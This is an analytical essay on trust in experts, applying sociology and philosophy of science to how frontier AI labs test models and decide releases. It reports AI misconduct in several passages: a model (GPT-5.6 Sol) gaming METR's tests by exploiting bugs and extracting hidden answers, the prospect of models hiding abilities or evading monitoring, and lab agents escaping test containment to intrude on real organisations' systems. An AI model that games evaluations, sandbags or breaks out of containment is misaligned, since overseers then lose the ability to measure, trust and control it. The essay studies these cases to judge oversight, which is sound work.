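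Experts can also persuade strangers with numbers. Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argued that experts turn to fixed rules of calculation when others distrust their judgement and have the power to challenge it. His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its choice of projects, and the Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for weighing costs against benefits. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, also made calculations but relied more on their own discretion.

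Benchmarks appeal to people for much the same reason. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that measuring performance with them "eliminates the ambiguity of human judgment", though it also describes them as proxies that need careful calibration. OpenAI's framework, which uses "holistic judgment", is closer to the French engineers' approach. If Porter is right, growing distrust will push the laboratories towards fixed scores and cut-offs. Michael Power found a similar shift towards checkable procedures in auditing. Fixed scores would make it harder for executives to sway a decision, but would also stop testers from acting on a danger that no score captures. They would still depend on judgement, because someone has to decide what to measure.

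### A measurement that depended on how testers counted cheating

METR had to make that decision when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses a set of software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited bugs in the testing environment or used prohibited methods. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and on others it put code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

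METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded those attempts instead, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

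Harry Collins used a dispute in physics to describe what he called the experimenters' regress. Around 1970, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors that found nothing. To know whether their detectors were good enough, they needed to know whether there were waves to find, and to know that, they needed a good detector. In Collins's account, physicists could not break this circle by arguing about the experiments alone, and they settled the matter partly on other grounds, such as how plausible the claimed waves were and whose work they trusted.

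Sol's score raises the same difficulty. Marking the cheating as failure is right if the model cheated because it could not do the task, but understates its ability if it cheated because that was easier. If the worry is what a model might do to a real company's systems, finding and exploiting a bug is part of the skill in question. A tester can't choose between the three figures without already having a fair idea of Sol's ability, which the test was supposed to measure.

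Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Anyone would suspect the scale, but only because they know roughly what boots weigh. METR likewise used outside knowledge, drawing on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It did not believe Sol would enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, placed Sol below even the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

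METR's reasoning was sensible, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model it was assessing. METR also extrapolated from earlier models, which would miss a sudden jump in capability, the most important thing for a test to catch.

A second circularity arises when testers judge a model by its conduct. METR found the model's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. A clean record is therefore reassuring only if the monitoring works, which testers cannot confirm from the record itself. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether the monitoring works, and that doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

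Some tests avoid the regress. When Astra attacked a hardened browser, a specialist could check whether the exploit ran without first agreeing with OpenAI about how capable the model was.

### Doubt inside the laboratory

If insiders struggle to measure their own models, they are probably less certain about them than people who only read the results. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern when he studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Engineers who worked on guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures. People one step removed, who managed the programmes or relied on the missiles, had fewer doubts. Doubt was higher again among people who were hostile to the technology or backed a rival weapon. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) is named after the dip that the middle group forms on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

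A similar pattern appears in climate science, where the researcher Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor in *Behind the climate hype*, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". AI seems to fit the pattern too. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger regards human extinction as a serious risk, while millions of people use Anthropic's products without seeming alarmed.

MacKenzie's curve fits AI laboratories only partly, because it covers one attitude at a time, and insiders can be doubtful about one thing and confident about another. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI systems that could take over AI research. Every interviewee from a frontier company engaged actively with the possibility and described regular discussions of it at work. The academics described a more sceptical culture, shaped by decades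 of unfulfilled promises about AI. Laboratory staff may therefore be more confident than academics about what AI will be able to do, and more worried than users about whether anyone can control it.

There are other explanations for the doubt that staff express. People who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team. Some of the more sceptical interviewees thought the companies had an incentive to exaggerate their models' capabilities to please investors, and warning that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful.

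Insiders who sincerely doubt their own work are not necessarily its best judges. Lahsen used participant observation and interviews to test MacKenzie's idea on climate modelling, and found that some modellers were less able than some users to see the faults in their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because teams in several places build parts of the same model. OpenAI's engineers had a similar blind spot about their agents' unauthorised traffic.

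MacKenzie's account still matters for release decisions, because the executives who approve a release, and the officials they brief, are mostly at the middle distance from the technical work where he found the least doubt. A tester's reservations could fade as results are summarised for people higher up. A regulator might therefore learn more from an hour with the testers than from a polished briefing. The dissent that OpenAI left out of its accounts of Astra would be among the most useful things it could disclose.

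### Experts before regulators and voters

Experts' findings come under different pressures when they decide what a company may sell. *The Fifth Branch* (1990), by Sheila Jasanoff, calls work done for such decisions regulatory science. Researchers produce it to a deadline, often from unpublished company studies and with disputed methods, under scrutiny from courts and legislators. Jasanoff studied the scientific advisers of American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the mid-1980s the EPA wanted to ban daminozide, a chemical that apple growers used, because it might cause cancer. The agency held back after a panel of advisers judged the studies inadequate, but moved against the chemical a few years later amid a public outcry.

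Jasanoff found that advisory bodies negotiated with the agency over where science ended and policy began, and that their authority was strongest when everyone then treated that line as a scientific one. A group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is well placed to do the same. If it reports that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, readers may take "sufficiently" for a technical finding. Jasanoff's account also suggests that more testing will not end disputes over releases, because whoever dislikes the result can attack the method. John Downer found that aviation regulators could not fully judge an aircraft themselves, so they judged the people who built it.

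The kind of argument that persuades the public also differs between countries. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared how the United States, Britain and Germany handled biotechnology. She used the term "civic epistemology" for the ways a society habitually tests the claims on which it bases public decisions. Americans tended to trust claims, often numerical ones, that had survived open challenge, often in court. The British put more faith in individuals with a record of public service, and the Germans in committees that included the relevant institutions.

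One system card is therefore unlikely to satisfy all three publics. Americans would want scores that an opponent could challenge, the British might ask who had vouched for the tests, and the Germans might ask which organizations had taken part. But national habits change, and Jasanoff's evidence comes from disputes over crops and embryos a generation ago.

Turner (2001), in *What is the Problem with Experts?*, sees two difficulties that experts pose for any liberal democracy. Their superior knowledge may make citizens' control a sham, and the state may stop being neutral between opinions if it pays for experts' views and gives them special status. He begins his answer by noting that the public can reject experts, and often does, so it matters which audience has accepted a given expert.

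A summary in P2P Foundation's *Experts* lists the five types Turner distinguishes:

- Experts such as physicists and doctors, whose expertise nearly everyone in a society acknowledges.
- Authors of self-help books and consultants, whom particular individuals choose to believe.
- Theologians, whose authority only members of their own sect recognise.
- Researchers at think tanks, who address the public with the support of influential parties that want their opinions accepted.
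- Specialists whose audience is a bureaucracy with discretionary powers, and whose proposals take effect through its procedures.

The last type seems to escape public judgement altogether, and Turner argues that expertise and democracy can in principle coexist even so.

A laboratory's staff can belong to several of these types at once. They resemble physicists when they judge whether Astra can break into a browser, since they can show a working attack to anyone competent to check it. When they estimate the probability that AI kills everyone, critics see them as more like a sect, or like researchers with a sponsor who has a stake in the results. They resemble the bureaucracy's specialists when they advise executives on a release. The danger is that people who trust the staff because their products work will also trust their estimates of risks that nobody outside the company can confirm.

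The sociologist Gil Eyal, a co-author of the 2026 paper on AI safety as a field, explains why relying on experts can weaken their authority. His research covers mistrust of experts on subjects from climate science to vaccines. According to Stanford PACS, he argues that the politicisation of science keeps recurring because of the "scientization of politics". Governments ask experts to settle political disputes, partly to avoid settling them in public. The experts' findings then determine who wins, so the losers have reason to attack the findings and hire their own experts. Trust falls, and governments seek more expertise to restore it.

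Eyal's account suggests that if legislators let the laboratories' test results decide how much danger the public should accept, people who dislike the outcome will attack the tests. Better tests would not prevent this, because the dispute would be about how much risk to accept. If legislators set that level openly, their opponents could challenge the decision instead of attacking the scientists.

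### Whether being believed shows that experts deserve it

One objection to all of these accounts is that they explain why people believe experts without showing whether the experts are right. Collins raised this question in the title of a paper, *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* Collins and Evans accept the objection. They ask why society should grant science legitimacy, and they warn that answering with a description of how society does grant it risks arguing in a circle.

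The objection is correct, and it also answers a lazy criticism of the laboratories. Boyle used social techniques to persuade people, but he was still largely right about air pressure. Showing that OpenAI has benefited from a helpful vocabulary does not show that Astra was unsafe to release.

The sociology is more useful when combined with the question of whether people would have believed the experts just as readily if the experts had been wrong. Vocabulary and boundary-work would have had the same effect either way, so belief that rests on them is almost no evidence that the experts are right. Passing a test that an independent body set in advance is some evidence, because the company could have failed it. Passing is much weaker evidence if the company chose the test after it knew the results.

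In the worst case, which *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) calls "institutional advantage", an institution's standing takes the place of real grounds for belief and nobody recognises the substitution. That standing may come from its market position or from its power to shape the evidence by which others judge it. OpenAI has that power when it decides which test results to publish. Outsiders have difficulty telling this advantage from knowledge because the money that gives a company its market position often also pays for the researchers who understand its models best.

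The long-term trend was weak evidence for METR's reassuring conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would have suggested the same answer even if Sol had been far ahead of its rivals. The other benchmark scores were stronger evidence because they might have come out differently in that case, provided that OpenAI shared them fully and Sol had not cheated on those tests too.

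## What a non-expert can check about an expert

Someone who cannot judge a safety test may still be able to judge the people who ran it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could look into any one of them, but not all of them in one lifetime.

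Hardwig argues that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to believe it. This holds even if she has not done the research, could never learn to do it, and would not understand the results. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Hardwig concludes that thinking for yourself is sometimes irrational. For example, a patient who reads a little about her illness and then diagnoses herself is relying on her own untrained judgement instead of a doctor's.

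Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the report came from. Executives who approve a model's release similarly rely on testers whose work they have not repeated. But one of the physicists expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years, whereas nobody outside OpenAI and the evaluators it admits can test one of its models before launch.

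Hardwig's argument works only if someone at the end of the chain of deference has the evidence, and only in subjects where sustained research makes experts less likely to be wrong. Both conditions hold for the claim that Astra can break into a hardened browser. They may not hold for the claim that a model is not hiding its abilities, because Astra could underperform on purpose without OpenAI's testers noticing. An outsider who defers to the company on that question may be relying on people who do not know the answer either.

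Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less among specialists, who can test each other's arguments directly. An outsider usually can't, so she has to give more weight to the expert's circumstances.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Hardwig later called a layperson's trust in experts blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, thinks it need not be. He imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests, and their track records.

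Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whether scientists are qualified, honest and responsive to criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. Her example is climate change. A reader could start at a Wikipedia article and, in a few clicks, find a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming.

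A novice can rarely follow an expert's argument well enough to accept its conclusion on the merits. Goldman suggests that she can still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert replies to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though he warns that a quick and fluent speaker may only be well coached. The larger problem is that novices seldom get to watch a debate about a release decision. When OpenAI released the original Astra in September 2026, it published its reasons, but no opponent had the same evidence.

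Outsiders can still check whether a company answers its published critics. Anderson uses the term "dialogic irrationality" for repeating a claim after others have refuted it, without responding to the refutation. A reader can see whether the company replied to the point without knowing who is right. For instance, Stelling and colleagues objected that OpenAI's framework did not detail the security measures for models at the Critical level. Anyone can look for those measures in the rewritten framework. Finding them would not show that they are adequate, but OpenAI would have little excuse for leaving them out.

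Credentials are good for ruling people out. Anderson ranks experts from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, up to active researchers and the leaders of a field, and a reader can place most people on this scale with a web search. A reader could use it to catch a company that had asked software engineers to judge the risk from biological weapons. The scale is less useful for choosing among qualified people who disagree, and many of the top-ranked experts in AI work for the companies. Credentials also describe past work, so a reader can't tell from them whether a brilliant researcher had only two days to run the test in question.

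Anderson also distrusts researchers who withhold data for no good reason, describe their methods too vaguely for others to repeat, or go to the press before they go to other specialists. A laboratory that publishes its system card on launch day seems to fail this test. A scrupulous laboratory would fail it too, because publishing every detail of a cyber test would help attackers. The test is therefore a poor way to tell scrupulous laboratories from others, unless an outsider can work out which omissions security requires.

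A non-expert can't rely on agreement among experts before a model launches, because few of them have examined it. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. That is sensible advice about a scientific theory, but if a regulator suspends judgement about a new model, the company releases it anyway unless the law requires her approval.

A non-expert can more easily check an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap might partly reflect which drugs companies choose to study, but it is large enough to justify caution about a developer's assessment of its own product. Checking interests does not help anyone choose between developers, since all of them gain from releasing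 models. Outside evaluators may have financial interests too.

### How much a second opinion adds

An outsider who knows that a company has an interest in saying "safe" still needs a way to decide how far to discount the statement, and probability theory offers one. She starts with the odds that the model is safe. She then multiplies them by the chance that the company would say "safe" if the model were safe, divided by the chance that it would say so if the model were unsafe.

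The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a model is safe, a probability of 0.90. The laboratory says "safe" with probability 0.98 if the model is safe and 0.60 if it is not. Its statement multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.60, or about 1.63, which raises them to 14.7 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. The statement is only weak evidence of safety, because the laboratory would probably have said the same about an unsafe model.

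A second opinion supports an expert's claim only if the person giving it is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, even if he is usually right. The same is true of a follower who sometimes disagrees, if he agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and also 80% of the time when the guru is wrong.

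The table applies this to an evaluator who agrees with the laboratory. In each case, the evaluator has a 0.98 probability of agreeing if the model is safe. The cases differ in how likely the evaluator is to agree when the laboratory is wrong.

| Second opinion (invented figures) | Chance of agreeing if the model is not safe | Probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.94 |
| The evaluator runs its own tests | 0.20 | 0.99 |
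| The evaluator sees the same selected evidence | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The evaluator always copies the laboratory's error | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The difference between 0.99 and 0.95 is large in terms of the danger that remains. Independent tests cut the chance that the model is unsafe from about 6% to little more than 1%, while a review of the company's own selection leaves it at about 5%. Adding more reviewers of that selection would help less than one might expect, because whatever misled one of them would probably mislead the rest.

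If the laboratory had instead said "not safe", the probability of safety would have fallen from 0.90 to about 0.31, because on the same figures it says this about 2% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. A laboratory's warning about its own model therefore deserves far more weight than its reassurance.

Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to be independent enough for her opinion to count. She can reach her conclusion by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or she can check the first expert's reasoning for flaws he missed. METR combined the two in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, running its own tasks but also relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. To judge such a review, an outsider should first ask what the evaluator examined that the company had not chosen.

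### What the incidents of 2026 show

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has a skill they lack. A track record is useful when experts make claims that only they can judge at the time but everyone can check later.

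Whenever laboratories test a dangerous capability, they claim that the model cannot reach anything outside the test. Few outsiders could have judged that claim about OpenAI's systems in the spring of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even non-experts could see that the claim had been false. The company had also taken about two months to understand the warning signs.

Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. It traced four intrusions to its own misconfigured tests, and each reached a real organisation's live systems. That is about one intrusion for every 35,000 transcripts it searched, but the rate may understate the problem, because some of the tests may have given the model no opportunity to get out, and the count depends on how well Anthropic searched.

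These incidents are strong evidence about containment and monitoring. Two leading developers wrongly believed their tests were sealed, and at least one was slow to find out. Such errors are serious when a company relies on containment for its most dangerous tests. The incidents are weaker evidence about other judgements. A team that misconfigures a network may still measure a model's hacking skill accurately, and the intrusions do not show that either company has released a model it should have withheld.

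Comparing developers by their incidents is unfair to those that search their records and publish what they find, because they will look worse than developers that never search. An outsider should ask each developer whether it has searched, how thoroughly, and who checked the result. Anthropic's search is evidence of its honesty, but also evidence that it was less careful earlier.

It is hard to judge from the outcome whether a lab was right to withhold a model. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that a driver can tell whether a mechanic's new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model it had released, presents the same difficulty. It may have prevented a disaster or merely delayed a useful product, and the absence of a disaster so far is consistent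 with both.

A company's record provides the least evidence about catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to run a 2% or a 0.1% risk of catastrophe with each release. Even at 2%, the company would probably get through ten releases unharmed, so ten safe releases would leave her only about 55% confident that the risk was 0.1%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the risk was below 0.1% per release, she would need to see about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Even that many would be enough only if every release carried the same risk, and developers keep making their models more capable.

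### Whether laypeople can use these tests

Levy accepts that Goldman and Anderson have identified real signs of expertise, but he denies that novices can use them to settle a dispute, because using them properly takes expertise they lack. A well-prepared lobbyist will often out-argue an honest scientist. Both sides of a long dispute can usually produce someone with excellent credentials, and each can accuse the other of financial bias. Scientists rely on one another constantly, so it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Even track records are open to dispute. For example, economists and epidemiologists argued over whether Covid lockdowns had done more good than harm.

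Levy compares a layperson who tries to settle such questions with an epistemic trespasser, an expert who makes confident judgements in someone else's field. If a good physicist is unreliable about epidemiology, a member of the public is unlikely to do better. Levy thinks people use the criteria mainly to extend the trust they already have, which leads them to more sources like the ones they started with, whether good or bad.

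Anderson herself reports evidence that people apply such tests badly. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate science authors, and varied the views attributed to them. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When he called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted him. His credentials were the same in both cases, so participants were judging him partly by whether they liked his message. If AI divides people along similar lines, many will judge a laboratory's testers in the same way.

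Anderson blames this on partisan media, social segregation and people's values, and thinks changes to public debate could help. Levy's objection applies even to fair-minded novices, because they still don't know enough. He would promote better trust instead of trying to equip novices to pick the right expert.

His argument is persuasive for disputes like the one over climate change, in which one side has worked to confuse the public. It is less persuasive for some questions about laboratories, because they concern procedure and have plain answers. A journalist can find out, without making judgments about cybersecurity, whether an evaluator ran its own tests or read a summary, whether the company could veto the report, and whether anyone set the passing score before seeing the results. She would still need a specialist she trusts to judge whether the tests were any good, but she could learn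 from these answers that an apparently independent endorsement had only repeated the company's view.

Skipper's *The Humility Heuristic* proposes a simpler rule, that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. OpenAI satisfied this rule when it disclosed that Astra could hide its abilities from testers. The rule is easy to apply, but also easy for companies to exploit once they know people use it. A company risks nothing by saying in general terms that AI is unpredictable. Naming a particular test it could not carry out, or a safeguard that failed, is better evidence of candour.

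People can also learn from experience whom to trust. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, built a computer model in which simulated people gradually give more weight to peers who outperform them. They used a large set of real people's probability judgements and labelled nobody an expert. The simulated communities learned to defer to the better judges, and learned faster when members shared information about reputations. This partly answers Levy, since the novices did not need to understand why the better judges were better. But they did need to see who had been right, and for catastrophic risks people may not get that feedback in time.

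Laboratories could build more of a track record for outsiders to check by making predictions on smaller questions. Before each launch, a company could publish dated predictions with probabilities attached, such as how soon outsiders will find a way past the model's refusals, or whether it will have to tighten a safeguard within three months. Anyone could score these later without training in AI. A good score would be weak evidence about the chance of a disaster, but repeated overconfidence about ordinary failures would give outsiders a reason to doubt the company's confidence about worse ones.

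## Which parts of a release decision are choices of value, and who may make them

Even a company that predicted its models' behaviour accurately would have to decide what chance of disaster to accept. No test can settle that, because the answer depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much good the model would do. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether the experts who measure a risk should also decide whether to accept it. Frontier AI developers usually measure the risk and make that decision themselves.

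### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence that it is safe than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects should demand that they are sound. Rudner also wondered how confident the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

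The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* explains it with animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Some animals get cancer even without exposure to dioxins, so researchers must decide how large a difference in cancer rates between exposed and unexposed animals counts as a real effect. A stricter standard leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Researchers can reduce both kinds of error only with a better test, such as one with more animals.

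OpenAI faced the same trade-off with Astra, and treated the model as Critical because it could not rule out that level. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had needed, without having established that the model required them. Both companies preferred a false alarm to a missed danger. That preference was reasonable, but it did not follow from the test results. A security researcher whose honest requests the safeguards block might have chosen differently.

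Douglas argues that people may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but never as evidence. An executive may ask for stronger proof that a model is safe because an attack on hospitals would be terrible, but she may not treat the revenue from a launch as a reason to think the model is safe.

### Whether experts could report a probability and stop there

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on that probability. Suppose a laboratory tests samples from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys. No single verdict of "safe" suits both, but each can weigh a probability against what is at stake.

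On Jeffrey's view, OpenAI's testers would report the chance that someone uses Astra to disable a hospital, and would let others decide whether it was acceptable. This would fit Christiano's proposal that citizens choose the aims of policy while experts find the means.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, and so has already judged the evidence good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his view.

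Douglas also answers that people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they affirm, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. She adds that researchers make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify an ambiguous observation or interpret the data. The people who use the final figure never see those choices and so cannot make them differently.

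METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates her second answer, because the result depended on how the testers counted the model's cheating. If METR had published only one of its three estimates, a regulator using it would have adopted METR's choice about which error to risk without knowing there had been a choice.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Douglas has refuted Jeffrey. Testers in a laboratory cannot remove every judgement from their work, but they could go a long way towards Jeffrey's ideal by showing how their conclusion changes when they make the doubtful choices differently. Somebody else could then make the final decision.

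A bigger practical obstacle is that testers often have no probability to report. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety framework in February, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk of someone using them to build a biological weapon is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

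### A simple rule for release

Imagine, though, that somebody did have a probability. A simple rule would be to release a model if its benefit is greater than the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss a disaster would cause. Rearranged, the rule permits release when

probability of disaster < benefit ÷ loss.

If a release would bring $1 billion of benefit and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the limit is one in a thousand, or 0.1%. All the figures in this example are invented.

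Every figure in this calculation except the probability depends on a choice of value. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would account for the whole trillion. Someone who thinks such a disaster would be ten times worse, perhaps because it would also bring down hospitals and governments, gets a limit ten times lower. The limit changes even more when the person deciding counts only their own gains and losses.

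| Whose gains and losses count | Benefit | Loss | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with the loss at $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Everyone's, with the loss valued ten times higher | $1 billion | $10 trillion | 0.01% |
| The company's, if it can lose at most $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Those of a country that hardly uses the model but suffers a tenth of the damage | $10 million | $100 billion | 0.01% |

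The company in the third row could accept a risk a thousand times greater than the country in the fourth row could accept, even though they agree about every fact. The company need not be dishonest or reckless to do so, because its own losses are limited and most of the damage would fall on other people.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses, as the first two rows do, avoids that bias, but a release could then pass the test because millions of customers each gain a little, even though all the harm falls on patients in hospitals that never bought the model. Those patients could reasonably object that a gain to somebody else does not compensate them.

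The rule also leaves out the option of delaying release, which a company usually has. Suppose the $1 billion of benefit arrives evenly over a year. A three-month delay to improve the safeguards then costs $250 million, which is worth paying if it lowers the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.025 percentage points. Delay could therefore be the better choice even when a model's risk is well within the 0.1% limit.

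But no company will make enough releases for its record to establish a probability this small. If honest estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, the rule gives no clear answer, and the decision depends on how cautious somebody wants to be. The most cautious policy Jeffrey discusses is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it would forbid release at any probability above zero, because losing $1 trillion is worse than forgoing $1 billion. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said we lack an account of when.

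### Thresholds and words such as "low"

Real safety frameworks rarely contain either half of this calculation. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a rough size for the loss but sets no limit on its probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose models could help people build biological weapons make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become "significantly more likely". A specialist can investigate how much more likely the harm has become, but whether the increase is significant depends on how much risk it would be reasonable to ask other people to accept.

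*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares its findings with those criteria. The order matters because people who already know the findings can choose criteria that the findings will meet. Anthropic follows a different procedure. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks from its models, and it has promised to explain in each report whether the benefits justify those risks. This is more candid than simply calling a model safe, because the company admits that it has weighed benefits against dangers. But the company still decides case by case what counts as justified.

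Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows how a release decision can depend on how readers interpret a few words. Misalignment means that a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. The report's headings describe unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If such misalignment always leads to catastrophe unless something mitigates it, one reader could fairly take the two phrases to mean 1% and 60%, and put the risk at 0.4%. Another could fairly take them to mean 0.1% and 70%, and put it at 0.03%. With a limit of 0.1%, the first reader would oppose the release and the second would allow it.

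Other headings call certain expected harms "low". "Unlikely" is a rough estimate of probability, but people who call a harm "low" are usually comparing it with a level they find tolerable. A company could make both kinds of statement easier to check by giving a range of figures beside each word and stating what level of harm it considers tolerable.

Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must also approve the report if a decision to proceed rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Outsiders therefore know which offices make the decision, but the people who hold those offices don't answer to the public.

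Marginal risk deserves extra scrutiny because it is easy to calculate in a way that favours release. A company that counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose has to count only the added benefit too. Suppose a new model would add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, for an expected extra loss of $500 million. The release would bring customers $1 billion of benefit, but they could get $900 million of that from similar models competitors already sell. Counting the full $1 billion makes the release look worthwhile, although the $100 million of benefit it adds is less than the expected loss.

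### How developers change their own rules

Outsiders who rely on a published threshold also rely on the company not to move it. Some changes are harmless, such as one Anthropic made in October 2024. It disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's public log of revisions lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

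A more serious dispute arose over Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had promised in its first policy, from 2023, to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without keeping this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing those capabilities, which the current policy lacked.

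Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, under which the board approves changes after consulting the trust. It also published the change, but readers had to open a marked-up copy of the document to find it because the main list of revisions omitted it. The company did not hide the change, but someone who had read and trusted the 2023 promise would have had no reason to look for it.

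The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The original policy had said that the safety levels "implicitly" required such a pause, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 divides the old commitments into safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do and more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

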